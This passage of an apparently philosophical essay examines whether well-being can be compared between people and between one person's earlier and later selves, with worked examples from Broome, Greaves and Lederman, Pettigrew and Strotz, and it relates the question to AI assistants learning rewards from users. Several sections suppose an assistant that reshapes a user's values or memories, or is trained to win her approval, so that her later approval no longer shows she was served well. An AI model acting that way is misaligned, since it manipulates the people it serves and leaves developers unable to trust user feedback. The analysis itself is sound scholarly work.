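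Some philosophers doubt that extended preferences make sense, since Ruth knows that she could not possibly be Sam. Matthew Adler treats them as beliefs about who would be better off, but then the comparison is part of the belief and does not come from preferences. Greaves and Lederman think there is a simpler answer. They borrow a case from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket before he realised that he was the shopper with the leaking bag. He learned a fact about his own place in the world, and people can have preferences about such facts too. Ruth can prefer to be Sam without forgetting who she is, just as a sick woman can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay sick.

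Harsanyi also needed everyone's extended preferences to agree. He argued that any difference between two people's preferences has a cause, such as their genes or upbringing, and that we can add these causes to the description of the lives being compared. Once the description includes everything that shapes a person's tastes, he thought, nothing would be left to make people disagree.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows where this goes wrong. Suppose that your preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on your age t. Either of these functions describes them:

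U = (t/100)·ln c + (1 − t/100)·ln e

V = ln c + (100/t − 1)·ln e

V is U multiplied by 100/t, so at any given age they rank all combinations of comfort and excitement in the same order. If comfort stays at 4 and excitement at 2, U rises from 0.87 to 1.04 between the ages of 25 and 50, while V falls from 3.47 to 2.08. We can't infer from either change whether you like getting older or are better off at 50, because the functions represent how your preferences over comfort and excitement depend on age, not any preference about age itself.

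The reward functions R_θ in Carroll and colleagues' model have the same structure, but they depend on the cognitive state θ instead of age. So a single formula that predicts everyone's choices is not evidence of a common scale.

Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, and he expects the adviser to have the opposite preference. Adding to the description of each life how the person came by those values doesn't remove the disagreement. Broome's own history still affects how he ranks the lives, because he can't set aside his values to compare lives in which he wouldn't have them.

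He also considers an argument that doesn't mention causes. If Broome had all of Sam's characteristics, nothing of Broome would be left, so Sam's life would be exactly as good for Broome as it is for Sam. The same would be true of anyone else who had all of Sam's characteristics. So if people prefer whatever would be better for them, they must agree about which life to prefer.

Broome accepts everything except the last step. His preference for Sam's life over Ruth's can hardly make Sam better off than Ruth. Preferences might instead reflect an independent fact about who is better off, but then only rational and well-informed preferences would have to agree. Broome thinks even these may differ because lives contain different kinds of goods, and there is often no objectively correct way to weigh them. He has no doubt that people's well-being can be compared, and he concludes in *Extended preferences*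 (1998) that the comparisons need a basis other than preference.

Greaves and Lederman show what can happen when extended preferences differ. Take Olga, who wants to be an academic, and Neil, who wants to be a banker. Suppose that each of them prefers arrangement W to arrangement Z for their own life. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Olga under Z than Neil under W, and would rather be Neil under Z than Olga under W. If we respect what each person wants for their own life and what everyone agrees on, we get this ranking:

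Olga under W > Olga under Z > Neil under W > Neil under Z > Olga under W.

Olga comes out better off under W than she is under W, which is impossible, even though neither person's own preferences are circular. Olga thinks Neil's life would be better under Z, whatever he wants, and he thinks the same about hers.

Someone who wants to keep the theory has three ways out, and Greaves and Lederman reject them all. She could let other people's preferences overrule what Olga wants for herself, but that gives up the idea that Olga is better off getting what she prefers. Or she could require rational and informed people to prefer whatever is in fact better. If such people still disagree widely, almost no two lives can be compared, since one rational person who thinks education is bad for people would be enough to stop us saying that it makes a life better. The last way out is to say that rational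 people would all agree. But then what Olga would prefer if she were fully informed depends on what Neil would prefer if he were, even if she has no interest in him. It also makes the theory circular, like explaining that 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that people with only true mathematical beliefs believe it. (Simply combining people's differing extended preferences into one ranking leads back to problems like Arrow's, which Greaves and Lederman discuss in a companion paper.)

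Even if everyone shared extended preferences, choice data would not normally show it, because nobody gets to choose between being Ana and being Ben. A researcher could ask people which they would prefer, but they would probably disagree.

At the end of their paper, Greaves and Lederman suggest two other approaches that use only preferences or desires. The first compares people by where an option stands in each person's own ranking. Rules that give everyone an equal range do this too. The second treats strength of desire as a basic fact of the same kind in everyone. We say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does, and on this approach that may simply be true. Each child's choices would reflect a mix of how strong the child's desire is and how consistently the child chooses.

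### Feelings

On another view, a choice matters more to Ana than to Ben if it makes a greater difference to how she will feel. This comparison doesn't require a common preference, but how strongly people feel can differ from how strongly they desire something, as the economist Arthur Pigou pointed out in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951). Some things people want turn out to disappoint them, and even without such mistakes, a desire may be stronger or weaker than the pleasure of satisfying it. So even if we knew how consistently Ana and Ben choose, and could work out exactly how much each wanted their preferred option, we might still be wrong about who would enjoy theirs more.

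Other evidence might help us compare people's satisfaction, but only with a further assumption. List imagines researchers with an ideal meter that goes up whenever a person's satisfaction goes up. It might measure facial expression, heart rate, brain activity or how quickly the person chooses. Suppose it reads 8 for Ana and 4 for Ben. To conclude that Ana is more satisfied, we have to assume that satisfaction produces readings in the same way in both of them. Every reading would be the same if Ana's satisfaction were ten times as great but each unit of it raised the meter a tenth as much.

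A brain scanner therefore wouldn't let us compare two people's values the way carrying the same thermometer between two rooms lets us compare their temperatures. A developer who fits Ana's and Ben's choices with the same β makes an assumption like List's, except that her "meter" is how often each person makes contradictory choices.

List describes three attitudes to assumptions of this kind. A realist thinks they can be literally true, for example because feelings just are brain states of a certain type, or depend on them in the same way in everyone. Harsanyi defended them as good scientific practice. He thought that if two people behave alike in every relevant way we can observe, a hidden difference between them would be a "completely gratuitous hypothesis." A sceptic replies that science gives us no more reason to assume they feel the same than to assume they feel different.

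The realist's position seems quite plausible for people with similar nervous systems who have just burned their hands. It is harder to apply to Ana and Ben, who behave differently. Under Harsanyi's principle, we shouldn't invent hidden differences between similar people, but we can't use it to decide whether Ben contradicts himself because he cares less or because he is distracted, and both explanations involve something we can't see. Even if we accept the principle, the large differences between people in the experiment with rotated bars are a reason not to assume the same β for everyone.

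### A shared list of goods

Some philosophers think that certain things make a life go better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Lists of these goods usually include understanding, achievement, friendship, freedom and health. On this view, the choice between A and B matters more for Ana than for Ben if she stands to gain or lose more of these goods. Greaves and Lederman give the example of a man whose $5 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation lets the charity give a bed net to one more child. The child can clearly expect to gain more health than the man loses in comfort.

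The facts that settle this case are mostly public, and they would be easier to find in medical records than in anyone's choices. But we can't work out from the list alone how much friendship is worth a given amount of achievement. If Broome is right that there is often no correct answer, this view can rank only some pairs of lives.

It also partly changes the question from what matters to people to what is good for them. If Ana cares nothing for achievement, a promotion may be good for her without mattering to her. A developer could reasonably use such a list to say that one person needed help more than another, but she still would not know whose learned reward was on the larger scale.

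### Comparison as translation

List thinks comparisons between people could be possible even if they are indeterminate. He likens them to translation, using an argument by the philosopher W. V. Quine. If someone says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears, we would naturally translate this as "Rabbit!", but it could also mean "Undetached rabbit part!" if we suitably changed how we translate other words. Quine thought that no evidence could settle which translation is right, and that there was no further fact to settle it. We still translate foreign languages, because convention and a preference for simple explanations favour one translation over its rivals.

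List argues that we can adopt the rule that the same observable signs mean the same satisfaction in everyone, as long as this fits the evidence. Or we can decide that certain conditions, such as being deprived of basic goods, count as equally bad for everyone. Either rule gives comparisons definite answers, so "This matters more to Ana than to Ben" can then be true relative to the rule. The observations we use to apply the rule may include people's choices.

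This is a good argument against the claim that comparison is impossible, but the analogy helps less when people's interests conflict. It rarely matters whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or rabbit parts. If one rule for comparing people gives Ana what she wants and another gives Ben what he wants, Ben will want to know why we chose the first. "It's our convention" is a poor answer, and a better one would probably have to appeal to fairness. List acknowledges that some of these choices are normative, so on this point he is close to Robbins.

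### Davidson on interpretation

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that we already compare people whenever we understand them. To work out what Ben believes and wants, we have to find him largely intelligible. Our only standard for that is our own beliefs and values, so we must fit his desires into the same framework as ours. We do the same with Ana's desires. According to Davidson, this gives us a basis for comparing Ana and Ben, although it won't settle the hard cases. His 1986 essay on the subject is reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), and Marcia Cavell summarises it in her introduction to that book.

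Davidson argues that we have no idea of what Ben's desires are "really" like apart from the best interpretation of him. A comparison based on that interpretation is therefore as objective as any judgement about a mind can be, even though it may seem to depend on who is interpreting. On this view, A matters more to Ana if it does so on the best overall interpretation of them both. The evidence for that interpretation includes their choices, what they say and their circumstances.

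The philosopher Barry Stroud had already objected, in 1968, to arguments that start from what we must assume in order to think or speak at all. He argued that they may show that we have to believe something, but not that it is true. *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* applies this objection to Davidson's argument and concludes that the argument fails as it stands, but that a weaker version still has some force against sceptics.

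In *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, Gandjour (2024) reports Ruth Weintraub's objection that Davidson imposes a single scale on people without comparing how strong their desires are. This seems to be the main difficulty. To understand Ben, we have to know that he wants dinner, that he would rather have chocolate crêpes than Marmite, and perhaps that he'd walk a mile for the crêpes but not two. All of this makes just as much sense if all his desires are twice as strong as we thought. Interpretation may require that people want recognisable things in a recognisable order, but it is not clear why it should also require a common unit for the strength of their desires.

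*Affect, desire and interpretation* tries to fill this gap by adding feelings to the facts that an interpretation has to fit. How pleasant a thing feels is rationally connected to how strongly a person desires it. If pleasantness can be compared between people, this connection would make their desires comparable too. Choice data would still not be enough, because an interpreter would also need to know how Ana and Ben feel. The comparison of their feelings would need its own defence.

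### What sceptics can explain

Everyone makes comparisons like these. List describes a cook who has to choose between Marmite pâté and chocolate crêpes for two guests. One grew up without Marmite and finds it revolting, while the other is a British Marmite enthusiast who would be only slightly disappointed to have crêpes instead. Most people would make the crêpes. In their companion paper, Greaves and Lederman add that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that the difference in well-being between them was greater than the difference between a child with an extra scoop of ice cream and a child without one.

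A sceptic like Robbins can explain much of this. People have to make joint decisions, so they learn shared rules for reading one another, and similar upbringings lead them to similar verdicts. The rules also respond to evidence. If the cook learns that the first guest was only joking about being revolted, she will reconsider without changing her values, because her rule treats real disgust differently from a joke. The sceptic can also explain why people so often fail to agree about close cases, where different rules give different answers.

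Some disagreements are harder for Robbins to account for. A Roman slave owner might claim that slaves barely feel the whip. If comparisons rest on value judgements, the owner has chosen a different rule from ours, and we can condemn him for that. But most of us also think he is wrong about what his slaves feel. Robbins could agree that there is a fact about what they feel and insist that nobody can observe it. He would then have to explain why the slaves' screams, which are much like the owner's own when he is hurt, are not good evidence about it.

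A stronger sceptic would have to say that the man who gave $5 for the bed net was wrong to think the child would gain more than he lost, because on her view there is no truth about who gains or loses more. Greaves and Lederman take it as obvious that there is, and would give up any theory of well-being that denied it. They add that sensible public policy depends on such comparisons. Even the cost–benefit methods meant to avoid them, they point out, in effect treat an extra dollar as worth the same to rich and poor. We would therefore lose a great deal if the sceptic were right, though she can accept that loss without contradicting herself.

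Coakley's *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good* describes the problem in its subtitle as "epistemic not impossible," and that seems right for extreme cases. The bed net and whip cases give us much better reasons to believe in comparable facts than any general theory has given us to doubt them. But the differences in those cases are so large that we can judge them without knowing anyone's scale precisely. The case of Ana and Ben is harder, and we can't tell from our everyday experience of comparing people which of them has more at stake.

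## Are a person's earlier and later selves easier to compare than two people?

Comparing two selves of one person is probably easier than comparing two people when the selves are a few days apart and want much the same things. Alice can remember last week's dinner, and she still has the brain that enjoyed it. These advantages shrink when a person's values change a great deal, and shrink further when an AI system caused the change, but designers most need the comparison in these cases.

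### Memory, one brain and shared plans

Alice has been both of her selves, so if she remembers how much her health mattered to her when she was worried, she can compare that with how much a burger matters to her now. Her memory would then give her a common measure for both selves, like a thermometer carried from the kitchen to the bedroom. Ana can't compare herself with Ben from memory in this way, because she has never been him.

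Having one body also makes a person's earlier and later selves easier to compare. List's imaginary satisfaction meter could compare Ana with Ben only if satisfaction produced readings in the same way in both. That assumption is easy to accept for Alice on Monday and Alice on Tuesday, but harder to accept for selves forty years apart or before and after a stroke.

People also make plans that span several selves. When Alice puts up with a sore arm after a vaccination to avoid a week of flu in winter, she trades one self's comfort for another's without needing any theory. But the trade doesn't show whether she judges that the flu would feel much worse than the sore arm or cares a lot about her future. The weights in Harsanyi's theorem have the same ambiguity.

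The main argument on the other side is that the self who makes the comparison is always one of the parties. Tom can weigh Ruth's claims against Sam's without being either of them. When Alice weighs her worried self against her contented self, she has to do it while worried, contented, or in some third state with its own outlook. Carroll and colleagues trace this point to Derek Parfit, who thought that nobody can evaluate their life timelessly, because people always evaluate it at a particular time.

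Suppose a woman asks her doctor to refuse her pain relief during labour, even if she begs for it. During labour she begs, and the next day she thanks the doctor for refusing. Her selves before and after labour agree, but neither is in pain. She certainly remembers that it hurt, but she may not remember accurately how much, and she has no way to check.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, allows that people may on average find it easier to empathise with their other selves than with other people, but he thinks this advantage disappears in the cases that trouble people most. For example, he had spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, and he isn't sure he could judge whether losing his job now would be better or worse than being a parent whose child had lost a job.

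### Plans that come undone

A person's earlier and later selves can disagree even when their preferences are measured on the same scale. In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz studied people who make a plan and then abandon it, such as those who intend to save for retirement but don't. He explained this by how they discount the future, meaning how much less they care about something because it is further away.

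Suppose Alice values the pleasure of a burger at 6 and the benefit of a healthy dinner, which she feels the next day, at 10. She divides the value of anything one day away by 2, two days away by 3, and three days away by 4. On Monday she plans Wednesday's dinner. The burger is worth 6/3 = 2 and the healthy dinner 10/4 = 2.5, so she plans to eat healthily. On Wednesday, the burger is worth 6 and the healthy dinner 10/2 = 5, so she orders the burger.

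Strotz showed that people avoid such reversals only if they discount at a constant rate. If Alice halved the value for each day of delay, she would compare 1.5 with 1.25 on Monday and 6 with 5 on Wednesday, and would choose the burger both times. People who don't discount at a constant rate can bind themselves in advance or limit themselves to plans they know they will carry out.

Both Alices in this example agree that the burger is worth 6 and the healthy dinner 10. They disagree because each gives extra weight to what is near her, so even a perfect common scale wouldn't settle their conflict. A designer would still have to decide whose weights to use. An observer who saw only that Alice switched dinners couldn't tell whether her weights caused the switch or burgers had become more valuable to her.

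Carroll and colleagues point out that Strotz kept the underlying preferences fixed, and that many later economists followed him in explaining apparent changes of taste as odd discounting. They accept that this works for many of the choices economists study, but not in general. It would be a strange description of Bob, who at first doesn't want conspiracy theories at all, whether now or later.

Thomas Schelling, another economist, began working on self-command in the late 1970s, under the name "egonomics." He wrote about people who want to give up smoking and know that they will want a cigarette later. They make rules for themselves and often ask somebody else to enforce them. Carroll and colleagues compare these enforcers to an AI assistant, which may be better at the job because it can commit to a plan, provided the person can't switch it off. They also note that the desirable course is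 usually clear in Schelling's cases, unlike in the case of Alice and her burgers, so the enforcer doesn't have to measure how badly the smoker wants the cigarette.

### Parfit on times and persons

Parfit discussed two theories about what a person has reason to do. According to the self-interest theory, she should do whatever is best for her over her whole life, even if it conflicts with what she wants now. According to the present-aim theory, she should be guided by what she wants now. Carroll and colleagues regard the present-aim theory as roughly equivalent to their initial-reward objective, perhaps with the assistant replanning at each step.

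In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued against the self-interest theory with an analogy between times and persons. On that theory, other people's aims give someone no reason to act, because they aren't his, but the aims he will have at seventy do, even if he doesn't share them now. A defender of the present-aim theory can ask why it should matter so much who has an aim but not at all when he has it. The self-interest theorist can't reply that only his own aims count, because that is the claim in dispute.

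Someone who thinks that Ana and Ben can't be compared has a similar problem with the two Alices, unless she can explain why belonging to the same life makes comparison possible. The obvious explanations are memory, character and lasting intentions, but Parfit emphasised that these connections come in degrees. For example, Alice remembers last week well and her childhood badly. If comparisons between selves depend on such connections, they should become less reliable as the connections weaken.

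The analogy is limited because Parfit was writing about reasons for action rather than measurement. A man may have good reason to care about himself at seventy without knowing how strongly he will feel about anything then. He might also know exactly how strongly he will feel and deny that this gives him a reason to save.

Parfit also described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a large estate. He plans to give the land to the peasants, but fears that he will lose his ideals with age. So he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. When he does ask, in middle age, his wife is in the same position as Alice's assistant. He had told her to think of him as having ceased to exist if he lost his ideals. If she takes him at his word, she is dealing with two men, and the older man isn't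 entitled to release her from her promise to the younger just because he remembers being young.

Pettigrew gives a less dramatic version. Fernando's pension scheme offers to send a tenth of his payments to effective charities once he retires, and the decision is binding. He wants to accept, but expects that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Neither preference is foolish or a temporary craving, so Schelling's kind of remedy doesn't help him decide.

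### Choices that change the chooser

Fernando's values will change whatever he does. The philosophical debate of the last two decades has focused on choices that themselves change the chooser's values, such as becoming a parent or emigrating. These choices resemble an assistant's decision whether to soothe Alice.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 2006 that nobody can make such "big decisions" rationally. A rational choice is based on the chooser's beliefs and desires, but a big decision replaces some of them. If the old self decides, the new self can object that she is the one who must live with the result. The new self can't decide, because she doesn't exist yet.

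In the same year, Krister Bykvist took a more hopeful view. He thought a person should consider how each self she might become would evaluate the life she would then be living. Carroll and colleagues object that this relies on the later selves' judgement, which may be a mistake if someone has improperly influenced them. Scale is also a problem, because the ratings a woman would give to her life as a parent and to her life without children come from selves with different values.

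The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned without it and also changes what she cares about. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, separate two difficulties. When a person's own experience is part of what she is choosing, she may lack good evidence for predicting its value. And if she foresees that her preferences will change, she has to decide whether to rely only on her present ones or defer to some extent to the later ones.

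The first difficulty is that memory, which seemed to make the comparison easier, covers only earlier selves. A parent can remember being childless, but someone who has never been a parent has no memory of parenthood to compare with her present life. When she chooses whether to have a child, she is in much the same position towards her future self as Ana is towards Ben. She can only watch other parents and ask them questions.

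### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew disagrees that rational choice breaks down in these cases. He suggests treating a person as a group of selves who must reach a joint decision. For each possible course of events s, the group's value is

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s).

Here U₁ to Uₙ are the values of the past, present and future selves who exist in that course of events, all measured on one scale. The weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and they may differ between courses of events. The person then picks the option with the highest expected value of U, using her present beliefs for the probabilities. He doesn't average beliefs, because every self wants her beliefs to be true and the present self can do no better than follow her evidence. He does average values, because a future self would have a complaint if the present self ignored what she wanted.

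His main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She slightly prefers conforming to directing herself, but police work leaves so little room for self-direction that she would find it frustrating with her present values. If she joined the police, however, she would come to value conformity more and enjoy the work.

| | Value to present Aneri | Value to the later Aneri who has this job |
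|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation officer | 5 | 5 |

Suppose Aneri gives no weight to her past selves, a weight of α to her present self and 1 − α to her later self. The police job is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job is worth 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71. With equal weights, the police job is worth 6.5 and the conservation job 5.

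Rescaling or shifting the later police officer's values can reverse this result. If we halve them, the police job is worth 3 now and 5 later. It then scores 4 with equal weights, and below 5 with any positive weight on the present self. If we instead subtract 4 from the original values, the job scores 4.5 with equal weights and again loses. The method therefore needs comparable levels as well as comparable units because, as with real-time reward, the choice helps determine which selves will exist.

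Pettigrew accepts that he needs a common scale for a person's earlier and later selves. He credits the philosopher R. A. Briggs with first raising the problem for selves, in 2015, and offers his own way of matching the selves' scales.

He also describes a difficulty that would remain even with a perfect scale. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home. Both value staying at home at 0. The film may be a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura gives 3 to the biography and −5 to the drama, and is 75% confident it is the biography. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75% confident it is the drama. Each therefore expects a value of 1 from going. But if we average their values for each kind of film, both kinds score −1, so the group should stay at home.

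So whether they go depends on whether we describe the outing as "seeing *Washington*" or list the two kinds of film. He constructs a similar case in which a person's beliefs and values change together after adopting a child. With equal weights, adopting scores 2 on a rough description and 0 on a detailed one, while not adopting scores 1. He argues that the difficulty can be solved, but anyone who applied his rule to learned rewards would need to choose the level of detail carefully.

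### Objections to the weights

Paul reviewed the book in 2022, and Carroll and colleagues report that it didn't convince her. She has replied elsewhere to the general idea that people can base such choices on evidence about how satisfied they will be. Someone could tell a man blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour after an operation. He would then know something about his future values, but not what it is like to see green.

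This seems a serious objection to deciding by imagining the alternatives, as people usually hope to. Whether it refutes a rule for averaging numbers is less clear, because Aneri could follow the rule without imagining anything. But she would need a source for the number 10. If she reads that police officers rate their satisfaction at 8 out of 10, she learns how they use a rating scale. To convert their 8 into her own units, she would have to know how good an 8 is, which is close to what Paul says she doesn't know.

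Carroll and colleagues think the weighted average is a significant step forward, but they raise two objections. One is that a person who sets her weights afresh at each decision may make inconsistent plans. Suppose Aneri always gives a weight of 0.8 to the self who is choosing and 0.2 to the other, and she can try police work for a month before deciding. Present Aneri would find the month useful if she then went into conservation, and she values that plan at 6.5. But the month would be enough to give her a police officer's values, by which a conservation job is worth only 1.

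| Plan | Value to present Aneri | Value to later Aneri | Score before the trial | Score after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation at once | 5 | 5 | 5 | No longer available |
| Trial, then conservation | 6.5 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Trial, then police | 3 | 10 | 4.4 | 8.6 |

Aneri begins the trial because she plans to leave after it. After the month, the self with a police officer's values gets a weight of 0.8, so she stays. She ends up with the plan that scored lowest at the start. All the values in the table are on one scale, so the reversal comes entirely from the change in weights, as it did with Strotz. An assistant could avoid it by fixing the weights on the first day, but the Aneri of the first day would then control the decision permanently.

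Their other objection is that a person's present values may already include the weights. When natural Bob rates a step with conspiracy theories, he presumably knows that he would enjoy them once converted. If his rating already counts that enjoyment, averaging his values with those of his converted self counts it twice. Suppose Aneri's 3 for police work consists of 1 for how the work suits her now and 2 because she expects to grow into it. With a weight of 0.6 for her present self, the police job scores 5.8 and wins, but without the extra 2 it scores 4.6 and loses.

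Carroll and colleagues report that Pettigrew's later work distinguishes between local values, which a self has at one time, and global values, which already give some weight to the local values of other times. Only local values should then go into the average, which answers the objection in theory. In practice, a designer who asks Alice what the assistant should do next month will probably get a mixture of the two, because she has no reason to leave her concern for her future self out of her answer.

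### Does one person's scale stay fixed?

Evidence on this question comes mostly from research on health and well-being. If someone rates her life at 6 in two different years, researchers usually treat the ratings as equal. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, list this among the field's standard assumptions, along with comparability between people and equal steps on the scale. They used long interviews to study how people arrive at their answers, and found evidence against the scales' simple validity.

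Medical researchers call this problem response shift. In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz divided it into three kinds of change. A patient may recalibrate, so that pain she would once have called severe now seems moderate. She may come to care more about her family and less about her job. Or she may come to understand "quality of life" differently. The first is a change in how she uses the scale, and the second a change in her values. The third is harder to classify, because she is in effect answering a different question.

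Researchers can look for recalibration by asking a patient twice about the same period. Suppose she rates her quality of life at 5 both before and after treatment. The researchers then ask how she would now rate her life before treatment, and she says 3. If her memory is right, she has improved by 2 points on her present scale, though her two original ratings showed no change. But she may have forgotten how well she felt, or may assume that the treatment must have helped. Researchers can't tell from the revised rating whether her scale changed or her memory is faulty, and her values may also have changed.

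Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, applied a related idea to a large British survey that follows the same people over time. If a woman gives the same rating two years running but says she is less satisfied than she was a year ago, she may have changed how she uses the scale. Kaiser used such memories to estimate these changes and correct for them. Factors that changed people's underlying satisfaction typically shifted their scale use in the same direction, and unemployment and widowhood had particularly strong effects. Taken at face value, this is evidence of changed scale use rather than changed values, and it suggests that scale use shifts most after major life events.

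The method depends on people remembering accurately, and there is evidence that they don't. In the British Household Panel Survey, more than 27,000 people were asked over 12 years whether they were more, less or equally satisfied compared with the year before. The economist Alberto Prati compared their answers with the ratings they had given each year and found widespread inconsistencies. Features of the rating scale couldn't explain them all, and some came from biased recall. So a woman whose memory contradicts her old rating may have changed how she uses the scale or may be misremembering, and the two answers alone don't show which. This weakens the best argument that one person's selves are easier to compare than two people.

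*Choices between patients.* Unlike satisfaction ratings, pairwise choices are the kind of data developers use to train reward functions. *Moral Change or Noise?* studied how stable such choices are by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs, six of which came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled. The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

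On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed it less often when nearly all the features favoured one patient than when the features were split between the two. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and time. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier and much smaller study of kidney allocation, also found that models fitted to one person's different sessions made significantly different predictions.

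The researchers resist calling the changed answers random noise, because the changes were related to how hard people found the choice, how many features they used and how long they took. But under the Bradley–Terry model, even someone whose values never change will answer less consistently when two patients seem almost equally deserving. Changed answers to hard questions therefore aren't good evidence of changed values.

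The shifts between sessions are better evidence that at least some people's judgement changed in some way. The researchers split the participants at the median both on how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and on how well their models from successive sessions agreed.

| | Models agreed well | Models agreed poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Inconsistent answers | 55 people | 153 people |

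Both groups with consistent answers tended to rely on fewer features over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts. The 153 people in the last group kept changing how much weight they gave different features. In one comparison, AI models trained on their choices made errors 16 percentage points more often than models of the steadiest group. In three of four tests, these errors became more common over time.

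The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show why a person changed, so the study shows instability but can't separate changed values from noise. It shows even less about scale, because choices like these don't determine the unit in which a person's values are measured. The participants were also laypeople judging imaginary patients, and two weeks is a short time, so larger changes may well appear over years.

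### Approval from a self that the AI helped to make

Suppose Alice has used an assistant for a year, and when its developer asks whether it has served her well, she says it has. She knows her own life better than anyone, remembers the year, and isn't lying, so her answer would normally be good evidence. It is weaker evidence if the assistant has changed the standards by which she judges.

A person's later approval of a decision can fail as evidence for it even when nobody has manipulated them. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but there is no such risk if she waits three months. Yet if she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait and have a different one. She would presumably love the other child just as much. Since she would later approve of either decision,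 her approval can't help her choose between them.

In the reverse case, Cheragh is wondering whether to write a novel that meets her present literary standards. If she writes it, her standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Since she will regret either choice, her later disapproval is just as uninformative.

Approval is evidence of good service only to the extent that it is more likely after good help than after bad. Suppose Alice would approve 90% of the time if the assistant had served her well and 30% of the time if it had served her badly. If the developer starts with a 50% probability that it served her well, her approval should raise that to 75%. Now suppose the assistant was trained to secure her approval, so that she would approve 95% of the time after good service and 90% after bad. The same approval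 then raises the probability only to about 51%, even though she is just as sincere.

In 2019, Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this kind of worry about "nudges," ways of presenting choices that steer people without forcing them. On one common test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers later judge that it made them better off. If the nudge leads to a transformative experience, they may approve only because the experience changed their values. Pettigrew tried to find another test. Carroll and colleagues describe his answer as requiring approval both before and after the nudge, judged by global values. They regard their own requirement, that no self prefer inaction, as a generalisation of his.

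Asking the earlier self as well is an improvement, since the assistant hadn't yet influenced her. But her veto would also block changes that she can't yet appreciate, and parents and teachers often bring about such changes. Dismissing every later judgement because somebody helped to shape it would be too strict. A recovered patient's gratitude for her treatment counts for something, partly because doctors have evidence of her recovery that doesn't depend on her gratitude. A blood test would give similar evidence about soothed Alice's health, but not about how much her health should matter to her.

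An assistant can also change how Alice remembers her earlier self. If it has spent a year telling her that her old worries were exaggerated, she may now remember them as milder or sillier than they were. She will then underrate how strongly her earlier self felt when she compares the two. Ruth could correct Sam if he described her feelings wrongly, but the earlier Alice is no longer there to object. A developer could keep a record of what Alice said, in her own words, before the assistant had any effect on her. That would preserve her earlier view, though she would still have described the strength of her feelings on her earlier self's own scale.

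## Can a rule put everyone on one scale?

Choices and memories don't reliably show how one person's scale relates to another's, but a designer can still adopt a rule that rescales everyone's values before adding them. This is called normalisation. If someone doubles all of one Alice's numbers, as in the earlier example of the two Alices, the usual rules all undo the doubling. But the rules give conflicting results even in very simple cases.

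### Equal ranges

The best-known rule gives everyone the same distance between their best option and their worst. If U_i(x) is a person's value for option x, and max_i and min_i are her highest and lowest values, her rescaled value is

V_i(x) = (U_i(x) − min_i) / (max_i − min_i).

Her best option is now worth 1 and her worst 0. The option with the highest sum of rescaled values wins.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999) show in *Relative Utilitarianism* that this is the only rule that meets a weakened version of Arrow's conditions when people have preferences between gambles. They mainly weaken independence. Their version lets the ranking of two options depend on how strongly people prefer one to the other, judged by how they compare both with the remaining options.

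Suppose Ruth and Sam's assistant must pick one of four plans for the weekend.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sam | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the numbers as they stand gives 20 for A and 2 for B. To make the ranges equal, we divide Ruth's values by 20 and leave Sam's unchanged. A then scores 1, B scores 1.05, C scores 1 and D scores 0, so the assistant picks B. That may be sensible if Ruth's 20 only reflects how someone measured her values, but it is less sensible if she badly wants A.

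The rule can't settle a disagreement between two evaluators when there are only two options. Each evaluator gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so the totals always tie. This happens when worried Alice prefers to refuse the burger and later Alice prefers to eat it.

### Hausman's argument

In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that equal ranges is the only correct rule if a person's well-being consists in getting what she prefers. Grilo (2026), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, posted a detailed AI-written summary of the argument, which Hausman said he thought was accurate. On this view, a value records only how high an outcome is in someone's own ranking. If Ruth and Sam each have the best life they can conceive of, both have their preferences completely satisfied. Anyone who says Ruth's best life is better than Sam's must be thinking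 of something other than preference satisfaction, such as how happy she would be. The same reasoning applies to their worst lives.

The argument works only if each person's ranking has a top and a bottom, and the ranking covers everything the person has ever conceived of, not just the available options. One odd result is that people who are good at imagining bliss are rated as worse off than people who aren't.

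Hausman thought the rule's results were morally unacceptable and concluded that well-being can't be the satisfaction of preferences. When critics such as James Griffin objected that people's best lives are obviously not equally good, he agreed, and said that this counted against the theory of well-being rather than against his account of what that theory implies.

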